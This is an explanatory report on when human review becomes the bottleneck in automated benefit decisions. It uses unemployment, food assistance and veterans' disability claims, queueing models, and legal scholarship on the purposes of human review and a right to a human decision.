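# When human review becomes the bottleneck in automated government decisions

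## How governments decide claims, and where people and machines take part

Claim adjudication means deciding whether the law entitles a person to a benefit or service, and to how much. It covers pensions, disability payments, food assistance, medical cover and unemployment support. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 roughly one in eight American adults received unemployment benefits and nearly 40 million people received food assistance. In fiscal year 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), a statement to Congress from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office.

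Civil servants used to do nearly all the work of deciding claims. Software now does part of it, and occasionally all of it. Lawmakers and agencies often respond by requiring human review, in which a public employee checks or makes the decision, before or after it takes effect.

### A disputed claim, from application to appeal

In the United States, federal law sets minimum standards for unemployment insurance, while each state writes its own detailed rules and decides the claims. Suppose a grocery store dismisses a stock clerk, and she applies for benefits. She writes on the form that the store let her go because business was slow, but the store says it fired her for coming in late.

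The agency has to establish whether she earned enough to qualify and why the job ended. Earnings are easier to check because employers file wage records every quarter, and the agency can compare her figures with theirs. The records run some months behind, so staff sometimes have to ask for recent pay. The agency usually has nothing on file about why the job ended, so it writes to the store, which typically has between four and 15 days to answer (Raderman and McCabe, *Separation Anxiety*, 2025). The reason matters because a worker who loses her job for lack of work qualifies, while one dismissed for misconduct generally does not.

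When the two accounts conflict, an adjudicator must investigate. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Claim Determination Standards Designed to Meet Department of Labor Criteria* (2005) places that duty on the agency, which may not pass it to the worker or the employer. The adjudicator must tell the clerk what the store has said and give her a chance to reply. The adjudicator must also collect facts, such as that a worker destroyed the machine he was operating, rather than conclusions such as "misconduct."

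A U.S. Department of Labor handbook for auditors, revised in 2012, sets out the questions to ask about a dismissal. In the clerk's case, they are what happened on the day the store fired her, what rule she broke, who warned her, when and how, whether the store had let earlier lateness pass, and why she was late again if she had been warned. A repeated offence is not automatically misconduct. This stage can take weeks. If the clerk replies that her shift manager had agreed to a later start, for example, someone has to contact the manager, allow at least two business days for a response, and try again if none comes.

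The adjudicator then applies state law to the facts, which may mean choosing between two accounts when no document shows which is true. If the clerk wins, the agency authorises payment. In Wisconsin, the system keeps a "hold" on a claim while a question about eligibility is open, and payment starts once the hold is removed. If she loses, she receives a written notice that gives the deciding facts, the reasoning, the section of law and her right to appeal. The explanation must be specific to her case, so a phrase such as "voluntary quit" is not enough on its own.

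Every quarter auditors re-examine a random sample of these decisions. They award up to 15 points each for the facts obtained from the claimant, the employer and other people, up to 45 for applying the law correctly and up to 10 for the written notice. A decision needs 95 points to pass. Because a gap in the facts also lowers the mark for the law, failing to ask one important question reduces the total to 80. Ho and colleagues calculate that from 2010 to 2019 states met the federal goal, a pass for three-quarters of sampled decisions, only 52 percent of the time.

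The audit is unlikely to help the clerk, because a state that issues 100,000 such decisions a year has to sample only 400 of them. Her remedy is to appeal, which leads to a hearing before an administrative law judge. The store can appeal too.

### Wrong decisions and late ones

The agency can get the clerk's claim wrong in two ways. It can refuse benefits she is legally entitled to (a wrongful refusal), or pay benefits she is not entitled to (a wrongful payment).

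*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, reports that wrongful refusals made up between 9 and 19 percent of all refusals over ten years. The figure comes from federal audits in which investigators draw refused claims at random and conduct new interviews. This is much better evidence than a count of successful appeals, which would leave out everyone who gave up. The audits continue, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives states the procedures for the 2025 samples of paid and refused claims.

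Raderman and McCabe cite an improper payment rate of 15.9 percent in 2024, or $6 billion. This rate can't be compared with O'Rourke's figure to tell which error is more common, because it is a share of money and O'Rourke's is a share of refusals. The improper payment rate also includes underpayments to eligible people.

Adjudicators working from the same evidence can mostly only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. If they believe employers more readily, they will pay fewer ineligible people but turn away more eligible ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors. In Canada, an employer must file a certificate stating why a job ended within five days of the end of the pay period, whether or not the worker plans to claim. Raderman and McCabe put the Canadian rate of improper payments at about 5 percent. The two countries' schemes differ in other ways, so the whole difference in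 their rates can't be attributed to the certificate. The certificate also wouldn't settle the clerk's case, because it records only the employer's version. But the Canadian example does show that some wrong decisions start with missing information, which a better adjudicator or algorithm can't supply.

Delay is a separate harm, because a late decision can be correct. If the agency pays the clerk the right amount four months after she applied, it has made neither kind of error, but she has still had to find four months' rent. A successful appeal also brings the money late, as O'Rourke points out. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, about 250,000 people, a tenth of initial applicants for unemployment benefits, waited more than 70 days for their first payment. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that nearly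 110,000 applicants to the Social Security disability programme died between 2008 and 2019 before they had a final decision. A favourable decision would have come too late for them, even if the wait caused none of the deaths.

Under federal policy, the agency must investigate a claim enough to be reasonably sure of its decision, but not so exhaustively that it unduly delays payment. The federal target is for 87 percent of first payments to go out within two or three weeks, depending on the state.

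### Rules, statistics and generated text

Fixed-rule software carries out instructions that people wrote in advance. If the clerk's earnings fall below the state's minimum, the software marks her ineligible. The same facts always give the same result, and a programmer can trace it to a particular rule. Agencies that run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance scheme, use bots of this kind to compare a renewal form with the existing file and "stage the case" for a worker. But a badly written rule causes errors in every case it applies to.

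A statistical model works from past cases. During the pandemic, Wisconsin and Google trained one on claims that people had already decided, and used it to score how likely each held claim was to be approved. The software then either lifted the hold or left the claim for a person. A state official said that the model had learned the eligibility rules from four million old claims and "made no mistakes". State auditors reported projected weekly error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent over its six months of use, and found that the agency had no proper procedure for monitoring accuracy after the initial tests. Those rates contradict the official's claim, but they do not show that the model did worse than staff, because Ho and colleagues caution that it is unclear how they compare with the federal audit scores for human decisions.

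Generative AI produces new text, including summaries, recommendations and reasons. Nevada contracted with Google for a tool that analyses the transcript of an appeal hearing and the evidence, then recommends a decision. It reportedly cuts the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes. Such a tool can handle material that fixed rules cannot, like the clerk's account of her conversation with the shift manager. It can also write a fluent explanation based on something nobody said. This is a serious fault in a notice of refusal, and federal auditors give the notice no points if the case file does not support the facts it cites. Thomas warns that even the designers of these systems may not fully understand how they generate their outputs, which makes errors harder to detect.

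### How much is left to a person

How much work is left for people depends on how an agency uses its software, not on the type of software. The Social Security Administration once used a statistical model to predict which disability appeals would succeed. The model marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate was 2.5 to 3 percent. This error could do little harm because staff used the predictions only to decide which files to open first, and the adjudicators never saw them. The same error could do more harm if the model issued the awards itself.

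In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) rank the possible uses of AI in unemployment claims by how much they are likely to influence the outcome, from reading scanned text to deciding the whole claim. They argue that safeguards should increase with that influence. Four uses along this range matter most for human review.

In the mildest, a person decides with software support. Decision support means software that gathers, summarises or recommends. The Social Security Administration's Insight program, for example, checks a draft decision for about 30 possible quality problems, and Glaze and colleagues stress that it neither decides anything nor proposes a remedy. The tools that VA is developing to gather medical evidence for veterans' claims belong here as well. Support does not always save time. When Connecticut introduced a SNAP renewal bot, the average number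 of days to a decision rose, and officials suspected that poorly trained workers did not trust the bot and repeated its work. (Days to a decision is a rough measure, since it also includes time spent waiting for claimants.)

In another arrangement, the machine drafts the decision and a person approves it. Nevada plans to work this way, and officials there say that a person reviews every decision. Thomas defines a "human in the loop" as someone who retains full control while the AI only provides recommendations or input. That definition fits both Nevada's referees and the users of Insight, although they work differently. An adjudicator who has questioned the clerk and the store forms a view and may then consult the software, whereas a referee with a finished draft starts from an answer and has to find reasons to doubt it.

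A person can also check a decision after it has taken effect. Martin and colleagues favour a "human alongside the loop", where agency staff regularly examine a random sample of the software's outputs. The quarterly audits already check human decisions this way. These checks don't delay payments, but a claimant whom the software has wrongly refused goes without money until someone finds the mistake, and she has to find it herself if her case is not in the sample.

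Finally, in end-to-end automation, software decides the claim and notifies the claimant with no agency staff involved. By May 2024, 28 states had mostly automated the decisions they make at the moment someone applies for Medicaid, the public health coverage for people with low incomes. VA has automated some decisions on benefits for veterans' survivors. In unemployment insurance, the U.S. Department of Labor accepts automated decisions on limited issues, such as whether a claimant looked for work that week, if the facts lead to only one conclusion. Otherwise, an adjudicator must step in. The system must also warn the claimant that her answer could affect her benefits, and let her change it.

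The clerk's dispute fails that test. Her claim would probably combine several arrangements: software compares her wages with the record without human help, a language model summarises the store's letter, and an adjudicator decides whether her lateness was misconduct. The US rule of merit staffing may require that adjudicator to be a civil servant hired on merit.

### The problem

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system to accuse about 40,000 residents of unemployment fraud. A later analysis found that 93 percent of the system's fraud findings were wrong, and most had taken effect before any person looked at them. Errors like these are why people insist on human review and why rules require it. But review capacity, the number of decisions that trained staff can properly check in a given time, grows only as agencies train more staff. Formal training for an unemployment adjudicator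 typically lasts six to eight weeks, and many take far longer to feel competent. If an agency's reviewers can check 1,000 draft decisions a week and the software gets one in ten wrong, they see about 100 wrong decisions a week. With better software that gets one in a hundred wrong, they see about ten. If that software also produces 5,000 drafts a week, 4,000 of them join a queue. Review has then become the bottleneck, the step with the least capacity relative to its load, which limits the output of the whole process. Claimants wait longer for a check that is less likely to change anything. The review requirement may therefore protect them less than before, although the remaining errors could be the most harmful ones, or ones that only a person would notice.

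## When human review limits how many claims are decided

The bottleneck in a process is the step where each week's work takes up the largest share of the hours staff have for it. Engineers call that share utilisation. If 1,000 claims a week each need 21 minutes of final review, they require 350 hours of work. Fourteen reviewers working 35 hours each have 490 hours, so their utilisation is 71 percent. The bottleneck need not be the slowest step. A medical examination might take an hour, but 100 examiners working the same 35 hours would spend only 29 percent of their time on those 1,000 claims.

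Human review limits how many claims are decided when its utilisation exceeds 100 percent, meaning that claims arrive faster than reviewers can finish them. Eight reviewers can finish only 800 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each week, so the queue grows by 200 a week, however fast the other steps are. Below 100 percent, claimants still wait for review, but every claim eventually gets through.

### How much automating the other steps can gain

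In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that when one part of a job is sped up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job gets. According to Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a claim takes 300 minutes of staff time, an invented figure, and 21 of those minutes are spent on final authorisation. The other 279 minutes are 93 percent of the work. If software makes that work ten times as fast, the claim takes about 49 minutes, and output per staff hour rises about sixfold. If software removes that work altogether, the claim still takes 21 minutes, and output per staff hour rises 300/21, or about 14 times. Software can raise output further only by shortening the review or letting people review fewer claims.

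The ceiling may be lower in practice, because a reviewer who first sees a claim as a finished draft has to read the file, while an official who gathered the evidence herself already knows it. If the review takes 42 minutes instead of 21, the agency can decide at most about seven times as many claims as before.

Even a sevenfold gain would be more than most agencies need. Human review becomes a bottleneck if managers cut reviewers along with the staff whose work the software has taken over, or if the number of claims grows to fill the new capacity.

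### Waiting before reviewers run out of time

Claims don't arrive evenly, and some take longer to check than others, so queues form even when reviewers have time to spare. The simplest model has one reviewer, claims that arrive at random moments, and review times that vary randomly (following an exponential distribution). If ρ is the reviewer's utilisation, she has on average ρ/(1 − ρ) claims on her desk, including the one she is reading. A new claim must wait for all of them, so its average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review.

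| Utilisation | Average wait, in reviews | Working time, if a review takes 21 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 21 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 6 hours 39 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 34 hours 39 minutes |

If a single reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, they decide 19 percent more claims, but the wait becomes nearly five times as long. Deciding another 4 percent more claims multiplies the wait by five again. Real offices have many reviewers sharing a queue, so waits are much shorter at the same utilisation, but they still rise steeply near 100 percent. A manager who keeps reviewers busy all the time therefore has no spare capacity for a week when more claims arrive or fewer reviewers are available.

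### Where veterans' claims wait

Little's law, another result from queueing theory, makes it possible to test whether review is delaying claims at a real agency. When a process is roughly steady, the average number of claims in it equals the number that leave each day times the average number of days a claim spends in it.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA processes 2M disability benefits claims in record time* (2026) reports just over two million decisions between the start of October 2025 and 1 June 2026, or about 8,200 a day, and an average of 78.6 days per claim. By Little's law, multiplying the daily rate by the average time implies about 650,000 claims in progress. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports 600,000 pending in July, close enough to suggest that the figures are consistent.

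About 80 percent of those pending claims, or 480,000, were still in evidence gathering. At 8,200 a day, that is 58 days' worth. The other 120,000, about 15 days' worth, were in all the remaining stages, including intake, rating the disability, authorising the decision and setting up payment. Instant final review would therefore have saved a veteran some part of those 15 days, so final review was not the main constraint on veterans' claims in July 2026.

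People who handle the claims describe the same pattern. In *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, an April 2026 statement to Congress for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, Gallucci places the bottlenecks almost entirely in obtaining records and medical examinations. The steps that VA controls directly are automated or take days, and a claim that arrives with all its evidence can get a rating within days. Much of the 58 days is therefore probably spent waiting for a hospital to send records or for the veteran's appointment, and extra reviewers would not shorten that wait.

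Staffing is more contentious. At a House hearing in July, Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that 2,700 claims examiners had been cut since January 2025 and that "letting the computer do the work" could not make up for the loss. VA replied that its tools help the remaining staff reach "faster and better decisions" and that a trained employee still decides every claim. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026) covers an earlier hearing, where a senior VA official said automation gets claims to a decision-maker sooner by fetching records and removing administrative steps.

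VA's output figures support its position. Keller (2026), in *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims*, reports that the average time to complete a claim fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 69.2 in October 2026, and that VA decided a record 3.11 million claims in fiscal year 2026. But the tools are not the only possible cause. According to Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years*, VA added 9,000 claims adjudicators between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, increasing its processing staff by more than a third, and brought back mandatory overtime in May 2025. Many of the new adjudicators would have been getting faster just as the cuts began.

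Some of the tools may also create delay. *Statement for the Record* (2026), by AFGE, the union that represents VA staff, says many private medical records spend 15 to 30 days in automated screening before a claims processor can see them. The software then sometimes misreads which conditions the veteran is claiming, or marks a claim as ready for rating when it isn't, and staff have to correct the mistakes. The union has jobs to protect and doesn't count the records affected. If the union is right, software accounts for a good part of the 58 days on those claims.

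Mistakes also create more work later, because staff have to handle returned claims again. When a veteran disputes a decision, VA can give it a "higher-level review". KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the share of these reviews that sent the decision back rose from about 23 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 35 percent in 2026, as VA expanded a tool that collects and summarises medical evidence. VA denies that the tool causes errors and points out that requests for such reviews quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. More requests would explain a higher number of errors, but wouldn't by themselves explain a higher share. VA's statistics don't separate human mistakes from automated ones, so the timing at most suggests that the tool is responsible. Whatever the cause, staff now have many more disputed decisions to review and more returned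 claims to reprocess.

Final review could still become the bottleneck at VA. The department plans to use its evidence tool on 90 percent of claims by the end of 2027, and Thomas notes that it is also exploring generative AI for "preliminary adjudication". At the July hearing, Orto, speaking for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, called for a qualified employee to review all AI-assisted work before a decision goes out (*PACT Act Implementation*). If better tools emptied the evidence queue over three months, the staff who rate and authorise claims would receive about 5,300 extra claims a day on top of the usual 8,200, and would probably fall behind. The surge would pass once the old queue had gone, since VA can't go on deciding more claims than veterans file. Review would remain the bottleneck only if VA reduced its review staff or received ever more claims.

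### When there were too few staff

State unemployment agencies ran out of capacity in 2020. Ho and colleagues report that early in the pandemic, new claims were 11 to 33 times their level in the preceding three months. Florida increased its staff by about 93 percent, one of the larger expansions. A state that increased its staff by that much and faced only the elevenfold rise would still have had nearly six times as many new claims per worker as before.

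Before the pandemic, states made roughly 90 percent of first payments within three weeks. The rate dropped to nearly 50 percent and did not get back above 80 percent until 2023. The share of decisions that passed the federal audit also fell, from over 80 percent to below 60 percent. Staff under pressure handle each case less well, which the simple queue model leaves out because it assumes that every review takes as long as it needs and only the wait grows.

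These figures cover all the work of adjudication, from calling employers to writing notices, not just checking finished decisions. Agencies also had to launch three new federal programmes, often on decades-old computer systems. The surge is therefore good evidence that a shortage of trained people can limit output, but weaker evidence about final review.

Staff shortages can also occur without a large rise in demand. The number of people receiving food assistance rose by only about 10 percent from 2019 to 2020, yet in 2023 twenty states met the 30-day deadline for less than 80 percent of applications. Alaska met it for 39 percent. Its officials said they had 142 adjudicators and needed nearly 200 to clear the backlog.

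Food assistance also offers a direct test of automating part of a case that a person must still decide. *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wroblewska, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a study for the federal government, examined fixed-rule bots in Connecticut, Georgia and New Mexico. Each bot entered a claimant's new details in the state's system, then created a task for a worker. Program rules required a worker to make the final decision on every case, so the bots could shorten each task but did not reduce the number of tasks.

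Connecticut staff who tested the bot expected it to save only about nine minutes a case. One worker guessed that research which used to take half an hour might now take 25 minutes. That would raise output by a fifth if research were the whole job and, by Amdahl's law, by less if it were only part of the job. For the bot to repay its cost at the volume it handled, it would have had to save workers 1.6 hours a case, which was more than they spent on an average case without it.

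In Connecticut, renewals that the bot processed in full took an average of 10.5 days to reach a decision, compared with 3.8 days for those that staff handled alone. The bot finished about two and a half days after the form arrived, and a worker made the decision about eight days after that. Wroblewska and colleagues could not establish why. Workers may have checked everything again, the cases may have sat in a task queue, or the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with. But eight days is far longer than it takes to read a renewal form, so most of it must have been waiting. Passing a case from software to a person puts it in another queue, where the wait can exceed the few minutes the software saved.

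Workers' opinion of the software also matters. Some workers in Connecticut mistook the bot for a colleague who was leaving work unfinished. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among AI-assisted projects. If she underrates the system, she spends too long on each project, and improvements in the AI raise joint output only slowly. If she overrates it, she may cut her effort so much that a better system leads to worse results overall. The model is theoretical, but the case in which she underrates the system resembles what officials suspected in Connecticut.

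Georgia did better, with lower payment error rates in its bot cases. The state recovered its costs within a year if workers saved even five to ten minutes a case. But decisions were not measurably faster there either. All these bots date from 2020 to 2022, and current AI could do far more of the research. That would not change the number of decisions awaiting a worker, which depends on the rule and on how many people apply.

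### When the load keeps growing

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that in some fields the review load will exceed what human reviewers can handle, however much institutions spend on them. The load is the number of items that need review times the minutes each one takes. If it grows at a compound rate while hiring adds about the same number of reviewers each year, it will eventually exceed the reviewers' capacity, however much spare capacity the institution starts with.

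The load reaches capacity after t years, when (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at). Here g is the annual growth of the load, s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the original capacity. An agency that uses 80 percent of its review time has an s of 1.25. If its load grows by 16 percent a year and it hires no one, it runs out of capacity in a year and a half. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it runs out in about three and a half years.

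One-off improvements add surprisingly little time before the review load exceeds capacity. If the load grows 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95 percent of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review.

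That remedy would be hard to apply to benefits, because people have a legal right to claim them. The forecast doesn't fully apply to benefits either. Naito has not calibrated the model on data, and intends it for fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can file and the number of filings can keep growing. Anyone may apply for unemployment benefits, but the number of people who lose a job in a given year is limited.

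Veterans' claims have nonetheless grown fast. VA received more than 3.15 million in fiscal year 2026, 80 percent above 2022, according to Keller (2026), in *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors*. That is about 16 percent a year, but the growth won't necessarily compound. A 2022 law widened eligibility for veterans exposed to toxic substances, and VA credits part of the rise to its own outreach. Thomas describes an earlier surge of 260,000 cases, created by VA's 2010 decision to presume that certain diseases linked to Agent Orange came from military service. Changes like these raise the workload in steps, and the agency can often anticipate them.

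The other assumption, that review capacity grows linearly, could also be wrong. If AI increases the number of claims each reviewer can check by some percentage every year, the load will overtake capacity only if it grows even faster. This would help claimants only if reviewers checked claims faster without checking them less thoroughly.

### Claims that AI helps to write

Claimants' use of AI might increase the number of claims and the time each one takes. A chatbot can tell someone that she probably qualifies, fill in the form, and turn two lines about a dismissal into four pages with legal citations. The number of claims could rise a lot. Ho and colleagues note that only a quarter of unemployed people applied for unemployment benefits in 2022, and that most of the rest believed they weren't eligible.

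Something similar has already happened where submissions are easy to count. Naito cites research on more than two million scientific preprints, which found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

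Preprints and patents are imperfect guides to benefits, because a researcher can always write another paper, but a dismissed worker has only one dismissal to claim for. Appeals seem more likely to increase, since many people with grounds to appeal have never done so, and AI can reduce the time needed to write a letter from a weekend to minutes. The fourfold rise in veterans' requests for higher-level review is consistent with this, but it began in 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and VA's totals don't separate the requests that AI helped to write. An agency could find out whether AI is adding to its workload by asking claimants on the form if they used it, and by tracking the length of their statements and the minutes staff spend on them.

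Some of the extra work would be worthwhile. If AI helps a worker whose claim was wrongly refused to appeal when she would otherwise have given up, the agency has more to do, but it also corrects a mistake it would never have heard about.

### Why agencies can't always hire their way out

If there are too few trained people, the obvious answer is to train more, and VA's recent history supports this. After the 2022 law, the number of claims pending for more than 125 days peaked at about 400,000 in January 2024. By the middle of 2026, after VA had hired more staff, used overtime and introduced new tools, the number was below 70,000. VA now plans to add more than 2,000 processors to a workforce of over 13,000, which suggests that it doesn't expect software alone to keep up.

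Two thousand people is an increase of about 15 percent. If claims kept growing by 16 percent a year and each worker's output stayed the same, the new workers would cover about one year's growth. VA would have to hire and train a slightly larger group the next year. Hiring can match steady growth for a long time if Congress keeps paying for it.

A sudden surge in claims is harder to meet by hiring. In 2020 Minnesota calculated that it needed about 4,000 staff for unemployment claims but had 1,500, and it called hiring that many impractical. Its staff grew by 42 percent. Training takes months, and experienced staff have to stop deciding claims to teach the recruits. After California's unemployment agency hired early in the pandemic, some of its tasks took two to five times as long.

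An agency could avoid this by keeping spare reviewers in quiet years. Federal funding makes that hard in unemployment insurance, because the money for administration rises and falls with the number of claims. Just before the pandemic, claims were at historic lows, and the funding had fallen by about a third in real terms since 2010.

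## What human review is for

An agency that can't hire enough reviewers has to decide which reviews it could do without, and that depends on what each one achieves. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers who require a "human in the loop" rarely say what that person should do, so nobody can tell whether the person is doing it. The paper lists nine possible roles. For benefit claims, these come down to six main purposes and a few that officials mention less openly.

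### Six purposes

Most people think of human review as a way to correct errors. A reviewer might notice that the software has read an old warning in the stock clerk's file as a recent one. Crootof and colleagues report that in Michigan's unemployment fraud cases, 44 percent of the findings a person had reviewed were wrong, less than half the error rate for the system alone. Even 44 percent is a terrible error rate, and the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the decision.

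A person can also use discretion in a case that the rules did not foresee. Suppose the store's scheduling app moved the clerk's shift to an earlier time overnight, and she arrived at her old time. A rule that treats a third late arrival as misconduct gives a clear but perhaps bad answer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) explains that officials who apply policy to individuals must balance treating everyone alike against responding to each person's circumstances, and that no objective formula sets this balance.

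Someone who loses a claim needs reasons, so that they can accept the decision or contest it. The official who gives those reasons has to understand how the software reached its result, because otherwise the explanation is a guess. The official doesn't need the power to change the result.

Someone must also be responsible for a wrong decision. Crootof and colleagues think it is fair to blame a reviewer who has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A reviewer without these may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and shielding the system and the people who designed or bought it. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. A confusing steering display had contributed to the collision, and the Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified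 version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such failures are often outside the reviewer's control, and that UK and EU law should assign responsibility without scapegoating.

Treating the claimant with respect is harder to define. On a strong view, a decision by software reduces the claimant to her data and so wrongs her even if it is correct. On a weaker view, respect means things a person usually provides, such as listening to her account and letting her challenge the result. This view leaves open whether something other than a person could provide them.

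The sixth purpose is a working fallback. If the software fails, someone has to be able to stop it and decide claims without it.

Crootof and colleagues also describe people whose role is to slow a system down, help the public use it, preserve jobs, or show that the agency has done something. They suspect that many humans in the loop mainly serve the last purpose. People who want to protect jobs often talk about errors instead, which confuses the debate because better software would reduce errors but put more jobs at risk.

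### Whether accurate software makes review unnecessary

There is a simple argument for ending review once software is good enough:

1. Review exists to make decisions accurate.
2. Software is more accurate than the people who review it.
3. Review delays decisions.
4. Agencies should therefore end review.

Accuracy is only one of the six purposes of human review, so the argument's premise is false as stated. A defender could reply that accuracy matters far more than the other five. That is plausible for a claimant who can't pay her rent, since a wrongful refusal leaves her just as poor even if it is courteous. But the defender then has to show that the gain in speed is worth more than whatever else the review provides.

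Martin and colleagues point out that nearly half of food assistance refusals in 2022 either rested on a wrong decision by a person or lacked proper notice, which makes the claim about accuracy easier to believe. But software that is more accurate on average can still do worse on hard cases. Suppose nine in ten benefit claims need only a wage check, and the tenth involves a disputed dismissal. Software gets 1 percent of the wage checks and 20 percent of the disputes wrong, while staff get 3 percent and 12 percent wrong. Overall, the software errs on 2.9 percent of claims and the staff on 3.9 percent, yet a claimant whose dismissal is disputed would be better off with the staff.

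The argument also rests on the wrong comparison. An agency deciding whether to keep review should compare software alone with software plus a reviewer. A reviewer who would do worse than the software by herself might still improve its decisions if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

An agency also has to decide what counts as an error. If it scores software by its agreement with past decisions, it learns how well the software copies its staff. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that this changes the nature of the decision. For example, software may count the clerk's late arrivals perfectly without assessing whether she was at fault.

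Human review before a decision causes delay, though for veterans' claims in July 2026 it accounted for at most part of 15 days. Auditing decisions afterward adds no delay. Some delay is useful, because a pause would have protected the people whose wages and tax refunds Michigan took by mistake.

Even if all three premises were true, they would support ending only the routine checks before a decision, not appeals or audits. But keeping the routine checks just in case they help would be a mistake. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the policies give a false sense of security, because most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. An agency can then adopt bad software on the promise that someone will watch it. Green would require the agency to justify the software in writing, with evidence that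 any human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

### The right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In 2022 a White House blueprint proposed that Americans should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a person, where appropriate. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for such a right.

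Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was wrongly refused housing assistance after an automated background check, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq argues that one error doesn't show that the system was bad, and that correcting Taylor's record leaves any flaw in place for everyone else, so her case is weaker support for human decisions than it seems. An agency also can't assume that only people who were wronged will ask for human review. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If fallible officials raise those grades, the appeals add errors.

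Huq also doubts that a human decision is more respectful than a machine's. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess her faults in a few minutes, and may prefer an impersonal machine. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a decision by a system that performs well and meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. Courts and regulators would look at the system as a whole.

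This would do more than individual review for people who never complain. It would do less for Taylor, who could learn that the system was well calibrated and still have nowhere to live. But Huq would not use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, and the clerk's dispute may require one, since misconduct is partly a question of blame.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, is more optimistic about automation and argues that it will advance the democratic values behind administrative law if used responsibly. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he endorses Huq's conclusion and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This comparison is too favorable to government,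 because an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere and the clerk can't apply to another unemployment agency. Coglianese also worries that an automated state could lack empathy, but he warns against exaggerating how much empathy existing bureaucracies have.

Legislatures delegate power to agencies, and Calo and Citron (2021) note in *The Automated Administrative State* that the usual justification is agencies' expertise and ability to adapt quickly. An agency gives up both when it hands its work to software its staff can't explain or alter, even if the software is accurate. Calo and Citron would let agencies adopt modern technology, but only when it strengthens the qualities that justify their power. A state could meet this demand without having a person review every claim, if its own staff understood the software well enough to change it.

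Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. The source of the data mattered far more than who or what made the decision. But Stone and Mittelstadt argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that researchers too often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy or efficiency. They base legitimacy on consent, reasons the public could share, and democratic authorisation, which a popular and accurate system could still lack.

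In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) cautions that automation both causes and cures errors, and that new procedures can weaken a government that already struggles to act. An opt-out can do this too. Martin and colleagues warn that if it covered even trivial uses of AI, such as checking a form for blank answers, agencies might have to run two systems and make everyone wait longer.

### Three ideas of a fair decision

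These writers disagree partly because they judge decisions by different standards. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, described three such standards in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the Social Security disability programme. He called them models of administrative justice, and he used "administrative justice" to mean the qualities of a process that give people reasons to accept its decisions.

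Under *bureaucratic rationality*, a just agency carries out the legislature's programme accurately and at reasonable cost. A bureaucrat would ask whether the clerk's lateness meets the state's definition of misconduct. Under *professional treatment*, an expert serves the person in front of her, as a doctor does. She would also ask why the clerk keeps being late and what work would suit her. Under *moral judgment*, a neutral decision-maker hears the parties and decides what each deserves. A judge would hear the clerk and the store, then decide whether the clerk was to blame. An agency can't fully satisfy all three, because long conversations cost money and individual judgement leads to different decisions in similar cases.

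Huq and Coglianese argue mainly from bureaucratic rationality, so they count better software as a large gain. Huq makes an exception for moral judgement and Coglianese for empathy, both of which belong to the other models. Calo and Citron are harder to classify. They value expertise, as the professional model does, but they mean the agency's skill in running a programme rather than an official's care for one client.

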